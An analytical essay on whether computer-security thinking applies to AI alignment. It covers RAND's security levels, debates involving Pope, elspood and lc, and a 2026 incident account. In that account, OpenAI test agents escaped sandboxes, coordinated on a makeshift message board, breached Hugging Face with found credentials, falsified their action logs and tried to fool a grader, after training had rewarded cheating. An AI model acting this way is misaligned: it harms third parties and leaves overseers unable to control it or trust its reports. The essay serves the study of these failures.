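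The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but agreed much less about the last two. Some thought SL3 would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

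The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to work out how AI companies can reach SL5. It wants them to be able to do so by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and special chips. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though according to the draft this does not mean they endorse all of it.

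Anthropic has published more than most companies about its own security. It uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards, including protection of the weights, that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but says that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

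In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic hopes that its current measures will leave the weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but it does not guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The company has built prototypes of isolated working environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, but it put off the matching physical security in favour of other work. It had already postponed part of this project in May because it thought that general hardening of its systems would improve safety more and sooner. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of hardening improvements by July 2027.

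These documents do not establish which of RAND's levels the company has reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about SL3, but that is a commentator's estimate, not the result of an inspection.

The list of assets to protect has grown. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. Some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limiting how fast data can leave the building will not protect it.

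### Deciding what to leave unfixed

A team that is supposed to complete a strong majority of the items on a list has to choose which ones to leave undone. Companies record known risks in a risk register, which RAND includes among its SL3 measures. Some entries will be cases of risk acceptance, a recorded decision to live with a known weakness because fixing it costs more than it is judged to save.

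A hypothetical company has a 5 per cent chance each year of a theft that would cost it $20 million. A new monitoring system costing $2 million a year would reduce that chance to 2 per cent. The expected yearly loss would fall from $1 million to $400,000, so the company would pay $2 million to save $600,000. It therefore records the risk in its risk register and does not buy the system.

Now suppose the theft would cause $1 billion of damage and the company counts all of it. The expected yearly loss would fall from $50 million to $20 million, so the company should pay $2 million to save $30 million. With these probabilities, the system is worth buying if the theft would cost more than about $67 million.

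But other people may bear much of the billion-dollar loss. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, fines and lost customers might cost the company only $50 million. The system would then save the company $1.5 million a year, and a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that SL5 has the same problem, because each additional layer of protection becomes much more expensive while benefits such as lower national security risks go to society as a whole. It therefore suggests that governments share the cost, guarantee purchases or provide common infrastructure.

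The pseudonymous writer elspood has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000. In a 2022 post on LessWrong, he discusses the American retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. A few of elspood's employers treated a breach as a threat to their existence, and he had to reconcile this privately with the fact that "TJX is up". In his experience, the harm from a breach often falls on customers and other victims. The share price is good evidence of what investors thought the breach would cost TJX, but it doesn't reflect the harm to the people whose data the thieves took.

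Some people think companies are right to be this relaxed about security. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, argued that thieves already have most people's credit card details, yet few people lose much because banks reimburse them. A hundredfold rise in fraud would ruin the banks, but they consider that unlikely, so they buy only some of the precautions their experts want. If the experts were right, the reader wrote, the world's financial system would be about to collapse. The reader concluded that treating every flaw as dangerous may suit someone designing one program, but is a poor way to allocate a large organisation's budget.

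Another reader replied that the bank's estimate might be wrong. Someone who sees many small holes should allow for the chance that they will unexpectedly grow, and should look at well-known disasters to judge how large they could get. This reader would not be reassured that other companies seemed calm unless those companies had some incentive to worry.

Suppose the invented company is 90 per cent sure that the theft would cost $20 million but allows a 10 per cent chance that it would cost $1 billion. The average cost is then $118 million, so the monitoring system saves about $3.5 million a year and is worth buying after all. It would be worth buying as long as the chance of the larger loss was above about 5 per cent.

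Applying this everywhere would be a mistake, because small doubts of this kind could justify more purchases than the company can afford, perhaps hundreds. Such doubts matter more where there is little experience to draw on. Banks see fraud every day and can measure it, so the first reader is probably right about credit cards. By 2024 RAND knew of only one or two leaks of a leading model's weights, and a company can learn little from them about the theft of a far more dangerous model.

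In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral also accepts that some products do not need much security. She says that fixing bugs as they appear is probably a better use of resources if the software is offline, handles no money or valuable data, and cannot injure anyone. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods. Coral asks her whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's cash, whether it could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and whether somebody checks paper receipts each evening, and Amber says no. Any risk manager might ask the same questions, because a company that can cover its worst day's losses and will notice them in time can tolerate many bugs.

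### Twenty years of the same flaws

Every year, elspood tested the same organisation's website and reported the same flaw. The site was vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types code into a form and the website later shows it to other visitors, whose browsers run it. Each time, the developers added filters for the code he had used, and the next year he found code that the filters missed. They could have solved the problem without guessing what he would type next by using output encoding, which converts the special characters in the text so that the browser displays the code instead of running it.

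This is Coral's distinction between ordinary paranoia and deep security, applied in a real company, and it is a clearer example than her password file. But elspood still recommends listing known attacks. The software industry needed many failed filters before most people understood the right solution, and he thinks one more example may be what makes somebody see it. He worries that alignment researchers will not see many real failures of each kind.

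He also tried to teach developers to expect abuse. For every new feature, they had to write at least three "abuser stories", such as a customer ordering 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, or paying minus $100 and then asking for a refund. Most engineers found the mindset hard to acquire, but a team's chances improved greatly if one or two of its members did acquire it.

In elspood's experience, the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how much its leaders supported security, mainly through the incentives they set. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Bonuses for leaders whose teams had few defects and fixed them quickly also helped. This is a practitioner's judgement, given without figures, but it fits the invented example, in which the decision depended on whose losses the manager counted.

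After a decade of this, elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible for developers to introduce. He found solutions that would work on a large scale for only about 80 per cent of the flaws in web applications. For example, buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, disappeared from web applications once developers could no longer manage memory directly. Such solutions restrict what developers can do, and he doubts that most AI research could proceed under similar restrictions.

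He ends the LessWrong post by applying this record to AI. He thinks very few complex programs would survive a year in which anyone could earn a million dollars by finding a flaw. If people still cannot write secure software after decades of practice, he argues, they should by default expect "total annihilation" from an unaligned AI with great optimisation power. He admits that he cannot describe how this would happen and is relying on intuition.

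Elspood's record is good evidence that a determined search will find flaws in complicated systems. Concluding that AI will kill everyone also requires assuming that the AI will conduct such a search, that a single success will be enough, and that nobody will be able to stop it or repair the damage in time. Web security doesn't support the last two assumptions. TJX, for example, is still in business after thieves broke into it. The argument also assumes that the AI is already unaligned, so it needs a separate reason to think that developers will build one that is. Elspood relies on his rule that a system has every failure its designers did not plan against, although he allows that one might be lucky and never trigger a given failure.

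His observation about leadership weakens the inference further. If incentives are the best predictor of defects, much software is insecure because companies did not want to pay for anything better, and its record makes security look harder than it would be for a company that tried. AI companies may also decide not to pay. And willingness to pay is probably not always enough, since elspood found no scalable solution for 20 per cent of web flaws.

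### Several layers or one that holds

Output encoding is close to what Coral wants from a main defence, because it should work whatever the attacker types. Security teams rarely have such a defence for everything they protect. They mostly rely on defence in depth, layering safeguards so that one failure does not give an attacker everything. From SL3 upwards, RAND asks for a growing number of layers and tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. State-backed groups may hold many zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't know about.

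The layers have to be independent, unlike Coral's seven keys, which were all on one disk. If the layers all run on the same software, a single zero-day may defeat them all. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for two encryption devices in a row on the links between sites, each from a different supplier, which would largely meet Coral's objection.

She is stricter about how much of a system has to be sound. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she tells Amber to build robustly everything that is exposed to an attacker, everything those parts interact with, and everything that interacts with them in turn. A commenter who claimed no expertise objected that good isolation makes this unnecessary, citing Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments. To a first approximation, only the software that keeps the compartments apart has to be perfect.

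Another reader called Qubes brilliant but pointed out that attackers can sometimes learn secrets from another compartment by timing its activity. Isolation also doesn't help when the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. The reader added that Qubes works because its designers put security ahead of fast graphics and convenience from the start, which is what Coral recommends. Judging by this exchange, she is right about priorities but overstates how much of the system has to be sound.

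A company guarding weights also has to use them, so it cannot keep only a hash, as a login system can with passwords it never needs to recover. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the chip that runs the model. The weights are still unencrypted during the computation, and the draft notes that makers of commercial AI chips do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks.

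The closest thing to a single defence that holds on its own is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. In the draft, its purpose is to prevent theft over the network even if other measures fail. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection can carry only 10 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled every computer inside would still need more than six years to send the weights out, even if the defenders did not know how the thief had got in.

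The drawback is that the same connection can carry only about 1,700 words of English a second for all users together, which is too little for a company that serves millions of customers. The draft is mainly meant for companies that use their best models internally to do AI research, but even they might have to give up training a model across several sites. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. A slow connection also does not stop an employee from walking out with the disks, so the draft requires people to work in pairs in the rooms that house the machines.

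## Does AI training have an adversary?

A thief who finds the network connection too slow may bribe an employee instead. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues that experience with thieves is a poor guide to alignment because AI training contains nothing that changes its plans in this way.

Pope made his case in 2023, in a long reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5 per cent. He took the security mindset to be the claim that intuitions from computer security are good predictors of which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. One reader objected that Schneier meant nothing of the kind in his essay, and that Pope seemed to be describing good programming habits. The objection is right about Schneier, but Pope was answering Yudkowsky, who does expect the lessons of security to apply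 to AI alignment.

### Pope's case against the analogy

Pope observes that most people find the security mindset counterintuitive. He takes this as a sign that few other fields reward it, since otherwise more people would have learned it. A reader replied that lawmaking and economics reward it too, because people in those fields also have to think about what the other side will do.

He then points out how fragile the products of security engineering are. If a programmer hashes a password before adding the salt, the salt is nearly useless, because a thief can cut it off and look up the rest in his list of hashed passwords. Switching ciphers halfway through a message will usually produce nonsense, and doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks at random will cause an explosion.

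Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, can withstand much more disruption. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training because this helps it handle new data, and many networks still work tolerably with two neighbouring layers swapped. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, arguing that both are so strange that people should be sceptical of intuitions from other fields.

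But this tolerance is about a network's average performance, and a security engineer worries about the exceptions. The login system with the misplaced salt also does well on average, since every user can still log in. Chatbots tolerate changes that would wreck a cipher, yet users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. A robust network can still fail in rare cases, so it matters a good deal whether anything is searching for those cases.

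Pope's better argument is that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and switch to whatever still gets through. The filters on elspood's client's website failed this way every year. Developers mostly train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers a little in whatever direction improves its score. If they find a method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution.

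Pope accepts that a model has adversaries once the public can use it, but says that they are the users. ChatGPT itself did not steer ordinary conversations towards a prompt that would free it from OpenAI's rules. He also doesn't think that a model must withstand every conceivable input. Extreme pain or starvation could make even a very moral person behave badly, but nobody concludes that her values are bad. Pope judges her by whether she seeks out such situations or avoids them. He thinks it is far easier to build an AI that avoids them than one that nothing can corrupt.

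To show that the security mindset is poorly suited to forming values, Pope imagined a parenting book on how to provably ensure that your children have exactly the goals you intend. A reader who lived with three small children suggested that he look into childproofing. The reader admitted that childproofing has little to do with values, and the suggestion does little to weaken Pope's point, since socket covers protect children from injury but don't shape their values.

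### A search that may produce a searcher

The same reader gave the most careful reply, agreeing that training is not trying to trick anyone. Developers supply examples and a scoring rule, and training searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The search is neutral, but if the scoring rule differs from what the developers want, the resulting program may pursue the wrong thing and be able to reason about the people who check it. The reader called this "thinking back", and concluded that developers need the security mindset when they choose the examples and the scoring rule.

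Pope accepted part of this. He wrote that if somebody created a misaligned AI, it would think about how to counter its developers, and the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he denied that this possibility makes present research adversarial, because an AI that does not exist yet cannot sabotage the work that might prevent it. He argued that developers should try not to create a hostile AI, since making any system safe against every level of hostile intelligence is probably impossible. Pope acknowledged that Yudkowsky shares this goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

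The reader and Pope therefore disagreed about how often a search for high scores finds a program that games the scoring rule. The reader thought that aligned AI was a narrow target and that most scoring rules would miss it. Pope thought that researchers had made enormous progress, mostly because a model first trained on a large amount of text tends to generalise from a few examples as people intend.

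For the rest, he advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions. He granted that this is not easy, since the reward often comes from another trained model whose exact behaviour its makers do not know. One reader replied that an AI whose trainers never rewarded a bad action might still find one later, in circumstances the training did not include. Another predicted that a model working for a long time towards a goal would have an incentive to jailbreak itself, because a way round its restrictions is useful for almost any task.

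### What a 1 per cent failure rate means

How reassuring Pope's 99 per cent is depends on what one counts. Suppose a company trains one model by a method that has a 1 per cent chance of giving it permanently bad values. That chance stays the same however many copies the company runs, because all the copies have the same values.

Now suppose that the model is mostly sound but has a 1 per cent chance of doing something seriously harmful on each long task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per task.

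A company that expects ten failures in 1,000 tasks might tolerate them if they are scattered and somebody can repair the damage. It is worse off if something seeks the failures out. An attacker who can choose among the 1,000 tasks will choose one of the ten that fail, so the method fails every time he attacks. If he cannot tell which tasks will fail but can keep trying, he needs about 100 attempts on average to find one. Coral's one-kilobyte program had the same weakness.

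The failures may also not be independent. If the first agent to find a way round the rules can tell the others, one failure can turn into hundreds.

Pope was writing about methods of producing an AI with good values, so he can reasonably use the first calculation. The second better fits the agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026, which could talk to one another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

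Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

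An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI had set its agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a particular flaw in a piece of software. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part.

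By OpenAI's account, the trouble began during training in May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service that supplied the agents with software, asking whether another agent could upload the file. Other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own, so the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet, and a month later they gained administrator rights over it. Their traffic took the service down on 4 July. Engineers investigated, closed the holes they found and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

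By the next day the agents had found another way to the internet and set up another message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials openly available online. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used these credentials, along with flaws that Hugging Face did not know about, to run their own commands on dozens of its servers and copy some private data and code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

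OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. They came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

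These figures show that the independent calculation captures little. If only one agent in 10,000 were inclined to set up a message board, a test with 20,000 agents would have about an 86 per cent chance of including at least one such agent. Once the board exists, the other agents' inclinations matter less. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. Some agents refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but the others continued it.

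### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's explanation of this behaviour fits Pope's view of how training works. Gradient descent strengthened whatever had earned a reward, including some cheating, but it had no adversarial intent.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a high reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a certain update time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often over one training run. Unauthorized communication did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

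Pope's advice not to reward bad actions was therefore sound, and OpenAI failed to follow it even though it had studied this kind of cheating for a decade. A grader that checks only the result rewards a stolen answer as highly as an honest one. OpenAI adds that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts, which an intelligent agent is often supposed to find.

The facts fit the reader's reply just as well. A neutral search for high scores had produced agents that looked for ways around their restrictions, especially when their tasks were hard and they had a long time to work on them. This is close to the reader's prediction that models would jailbreak themselves.

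The July break-in also weakens Pope's claim that training does not adapt to a defence. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the first route to the internet were open. The engineers blocked the old route, but rebuilding a server could not remove the model's tendency to look for one. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. If so, the new defences failed within days for much the same reason as the filters used by elspood's client, although no intelligent opponent had planned it.

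This part of the story relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether such misbehaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

### What the agents were after

According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that nobody can exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's targets through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

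The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would read the record of their work to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the grader. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the grader worked rather than in stealing answers.

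OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the stealing, and describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It adds that worries about the grader kept many agents going long after they had the correct flag. On either account, the agents were after a higher score. But the grader they were trying to fool did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so agents that had the correct one could have submitted it without doing any more work.

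Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to replace its stolen credentials, which is consistent with Coral's view that search matters more than malice.

It is less clear whether these agents were "thinking back" at their developers. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent falsified some entries, though METR saw this only in small experiments. In the cases METR examined, the agents' intended target of deception was the automated grader, not a human. An agent that aims to fool a grader is a much narrower opponent than the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears. But developers rely on automated graders to measure what their models can do, so an agent that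 fools the grader also misleads them.

METR's finding about motive is the best evidence available, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents at work, most extremely long. They read a small part themselves and gave the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information, although METR says it has noted any omission that matters to its conclusions.

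### Design or practice

A better designer and a better security team would have prevented different parts of this. In the table, "design" means that a search found a route nobody had imagined. "Practice" means that the company didn't configure, monitor or respond as well as it already knew how to.

| What happened | Type of failure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded agents for cheating | Design | Agents found routes to a reward that the graders did not check |
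| Agents turned a software service into a message board | Design | Nobody had built it for communication |
| Agents reached the internet through unknown flaws in that service | Design at first, then practice | By July OpenAI knew that agents were using the service as a way out |
| Many agents shared one login to the service | Practice | It made the principle of least privilege hard to apply |
| A team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance | Practice | The warning did not reach the right people |
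| An alert on 27 June led to the test, which continued | Practice | Staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| Software that monitors agents' reasoning was not running on these tests | Practice | OpenAI already used it elsewhere |
| OpenAI connected its agents with the attack a week after it ended | Practice | Slow detection |
| Anthropic's models breached other organisations during misconfigured tests | Practice, as far as the access is concerned | Wrong configuration |

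The third row is the hardest to classify. The agents used a new flaw in July, and no team can patch a flaw it doesn't know about. But the sandbox's isolation depended on the assumption that a service with its own internet connection would only deliver software. Coral would have wanted that assumption written down. After the agents had broken it once, OpenAI fixed the specific holes it had found and kept relying on the service, which is ordinary paranoia at best.

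Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's findings as a series of signals that the company missed or did not act on. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the unknown attacker had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity inside its own network, where the agents had moved on to new targets. It connected the agents to the breach on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

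Most of the rows are failures of practice, and they gave OpenAI several chances to stop the agents before anyone outside was harmed. Acting on what its staff had already seen would have helped more than greater imagination. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI got better at recognising this behaviour after it knew what to look for. But the agents wrote down their plans so openly that even a mediocre monitor might have detected them.

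Better security practice would have caught these agents sooner, but it would not have stopped training from producing them. A company that relied on security practice alone would need to catch every such group in time.

Anthropic's case looks more like a failure of practice alone, but less is known about it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems. Whether there was also a failure of design depends on whether the models knew the targets were real. If they mistook a real company for a practice target, they were following a bad instruction, but if they noticed the difference and carried on, they had the same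 problem as OpenAI's agents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new security measures are designed as if its own agents were attackers. It removed the software service from the environment where the agents had misused it. Code it considers risky must now run inside stronger sandboxes, behind two layers of network controls. The company also uses its own models to attack these defences and find the gaps first. OpenAI advises other organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust. This is ordinary defence in depth, and it is close to what RAND recommends against state-backed groups.

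OpenAI has also changed what happens when an alarm goes off. In June the staff could let the test run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system that will automatically stop a test if nobody responds. In security terms, its tests used to fail open and are now supposed to fail closed, like Yudkowsky's self-improving AI.

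OpenAI's alignment work follows Pope's advice more closely than Yudkowsky's. The company is using more graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead because another agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

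OpenAI also found that the safeguards in ChatGPT, the standing instructions and software that surround its models, could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is about as good as Pope's 99 per cent. If the safeguards removed 99 of every 100 attackers, seven of the 700 would remain. According to METR, a single agent had found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. The safeguards would have made the attack much less likely, but with tens of thousands of agents at work, some risk would remain.

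Much now depends on the software that monitors the agents' reasoning. OpenAI requires it for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It would have worked well in July because the agents, which went to great lengths to falsify the records of their actions, did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. METR is not sure why, but suggests the reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If a company began to lower an agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning, training would favour agents that behave well, but also agents that behave badly and write nothing suspicious. Gradient descent would still not be an adversary, but the monitor might miss more and more bad behaviour.

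## Argument or demonstration as evidence of a flaw

The warning that a monitor could gradually stop working is an argument about something that might happen. Hackers answer such arguments with "POC or GTFO", a rude way of saying "show a proof of concept or get out". A proof of concept is a working demonstration that a claimed flaw can be exploited. Under this norm, a hacker gains status by breaking a product, or at least a toy program with the same fault, rather than by arguing well that the product is insecure.

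The pseudonymous writer lc recommended the norm to alignment researchers in a 2023 LessWrong post, *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. ("Wordcelism" is internet slang for being better with words than with things that have to work.) lc thought that alignment researchers were sincere but lacked a check that security researchers had needed despite getting much faster feedback.

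### Forgotten false alarms

lc's case begins with how people remember predictions. Nobody notices the large company that was not attacked this year. Someone who warns of an attack that never comes loses little, because everyone forgets the warning within a few years. Someone who correctly calls an attack unimportant gains little, because this later seems obvious. The easiest way to look wise is therefore to list everything that could go wrong. If a blogger confidently predicts 20 disasters and three of them happen, readers who remember only the three will trust him, although he was wrong 17 times.

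Financial incentives make this worse in computer security, because researchers earn more when companies fear more attacks, and journalists have no story if an attack turns out to be impractical. lc did not extend this point to alignment, where funding seemed to depend much less on how obvious the danger was.

lc was most worried that inexperienced attackers are bad at imagining defenders. They easily invent attacks that would convince an ordinary programmer, and then find that the attacks "almost" work. For example, Rowhammer is a way of corrupting a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring parts of it. lc wrote that such discoveries usually fail in practice because of small details, some of which careful engineers at cloud companies chose for that purpose. Chess players call a similar mistake "seeing ghosts", when someone who cannot analyse a position properly starts defending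 against threats that aren't there.

lc illustrates the remedy with two imaginary conversations about fingerd, a small network program of the 1980s. In the first, a partygoer warns its developer that the programming language C makes it easy to corrupt memory by accident. He guesses that an attacker could overwrite the program's own code. They agree to write-protect the code and be careful, but the guess was wrong, and years later a different attack on the same weakness takes down most of the internet.

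In the second conversation, the developer demands a proof of concept. The partygoer needs eight weeks to produce one, and discovers in the process that he had misunderstood the problem. His sample program sets aside 64 bytes for a password but never checks the password's length. The computer stores the address of the next instruction to run 800 bytes past the end of that space. He sends 868 bytes, and the last four replace that address with one that leads to commands hidden in the password. The developer now knows what to prevent, and makes the computer refuse to run anything stored in the part of memory that holds the password.

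lc admits that this defence fails too. An attacker eventually strings together fragments of the program's existing code, so he has no need to run anything of his own. The lasting solution, according to lc, was to change the language or the compiler so that such corruption could not happen at all. This is deep security in Yudkowsky's sense, and neither conversation arrives at it. The demonstration gave the developer accurate knowledge of one attack, and he blocked that attack. The norm is therefore better at correcting false beliefs about a flaw than at finding the right cure.

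One reader complained that the comparison was unfair, because anyone would do better with eight weeks than with five minutes at a party. The reply was that someone who already understood the problem would not need eight weeks, and that the person who took eight weeks spent most of them finding out that he didn't understand it. Another reader pointed out that in 2023 hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies had a model worth attacking. lc replied that researchers could still look for many of the predicted failures in publicly available models, just as the partygoer, lacking fingerd's code, wrote a sample program.

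### Mozilla's crashes

In a separate discussion on LessWrong, one participant went further than lc and claimed that "POC or GTFO" was the security mindset. Another replied with an example from Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, which had fixed several crashes, some with signs of memory corruption. Nobody had used them to break into anything, but Mozilla wrote that "we presume that with enough effort at least some of these could be exploited". It treated the fix as an urgent security update and kept the details private until the fix was ready. OpenBSD's developers treat crashes similarly.

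lc agreed that the first participant had distorted the post, but did not accept that Mozilla's caution helped the alignment researchers. Security researchers have turned very similar faults into tens of thousands of serious attacks, so Mozilla did not need a new demonstration for each crash. Alignment researchers have no such record, and do not even agree among themselves about what the real problems are. If one of them claimed to have averted a catastrophe by fixing something comparable to a crash, nobody could tell whether the claim was true.

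This answer is good, but it still allows a demonstration to cover a whole class of flaws. It also leaves out cases where theory was enough. One commenter recalled that cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on protecting data from quantum computers, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. The cryptographers had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers behind real encryption keys, which are hundreds of digits long, so they only had to guess whether anyone would build one. Arguments about misaligned AI are rarely that rigorous. Hay's point that AIXI would seize its own reward signal comes close, but AIXI is an idealised agent that nobody can build.

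### Two burdens of proof

The most useful contribution to the Mozilla discussion was a distinction between two situations. In the first, Alice tells Bob that his software has a particular vulnerability. Bob may reasonably ask her to demonstrate it, since plausible stories about particular flaws are easy to invent and mostly wrong. In the second, Bob says he is 99.99999 per cent sure his software has no critical vulnerability. Alice can doubt this without having found one. If she mentions a possible flaw, she is only illustrating how he might be wrong, and refuting her example would not make his number any more credible.

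To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone in his claim that fewer than one in ten million programs like his have such a flaw, Bob would need about 30 million comparable programs in which nobody had missed one.

One participant objected that Alice's doubt depends on software's terrible record. The richest companies employ the best programmers and still release patches every month, while AI has no comparable history of failed safety claims. Someone replied that waiting for years of experience with unaligned AI before worrying about it would be a bad plan. Both are right, because the objection is about how confident one can be that AI is dangerous, and the reply is about what to do in the meantime. A former web developer made the same distinction elsewhere on the site. He often thought his code probably had a particular weakness that he had no time to fix, but he did not conclude that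 the weakness was absent.

Yudkowsky's own claims also fall on both sides of this distinction. His claim that no AI company has shown its methods to be safe puts the burden of proof on the companies. When he and Soares say that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, they are in Alice's first position, making a specific and very confident prediction. A reader can accept the first claim without the second. A company that admits it does not know whether its system is safe avoids Bob's mistake, but it still has to justify releasing the system.

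### When the demonstration would be the disaster

A hacker can demonstrate an attack on a spare computer and switch it off afterwards. Nobody can safely demonstrate an AI taking control from humanity, because a successful demonstration would cause the disaster it was meant to warn about. One reader of lc's post said he would not want a proof of concept (POC) of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested softening the norm of requiring one to something like "POC, or admit you're unsure".

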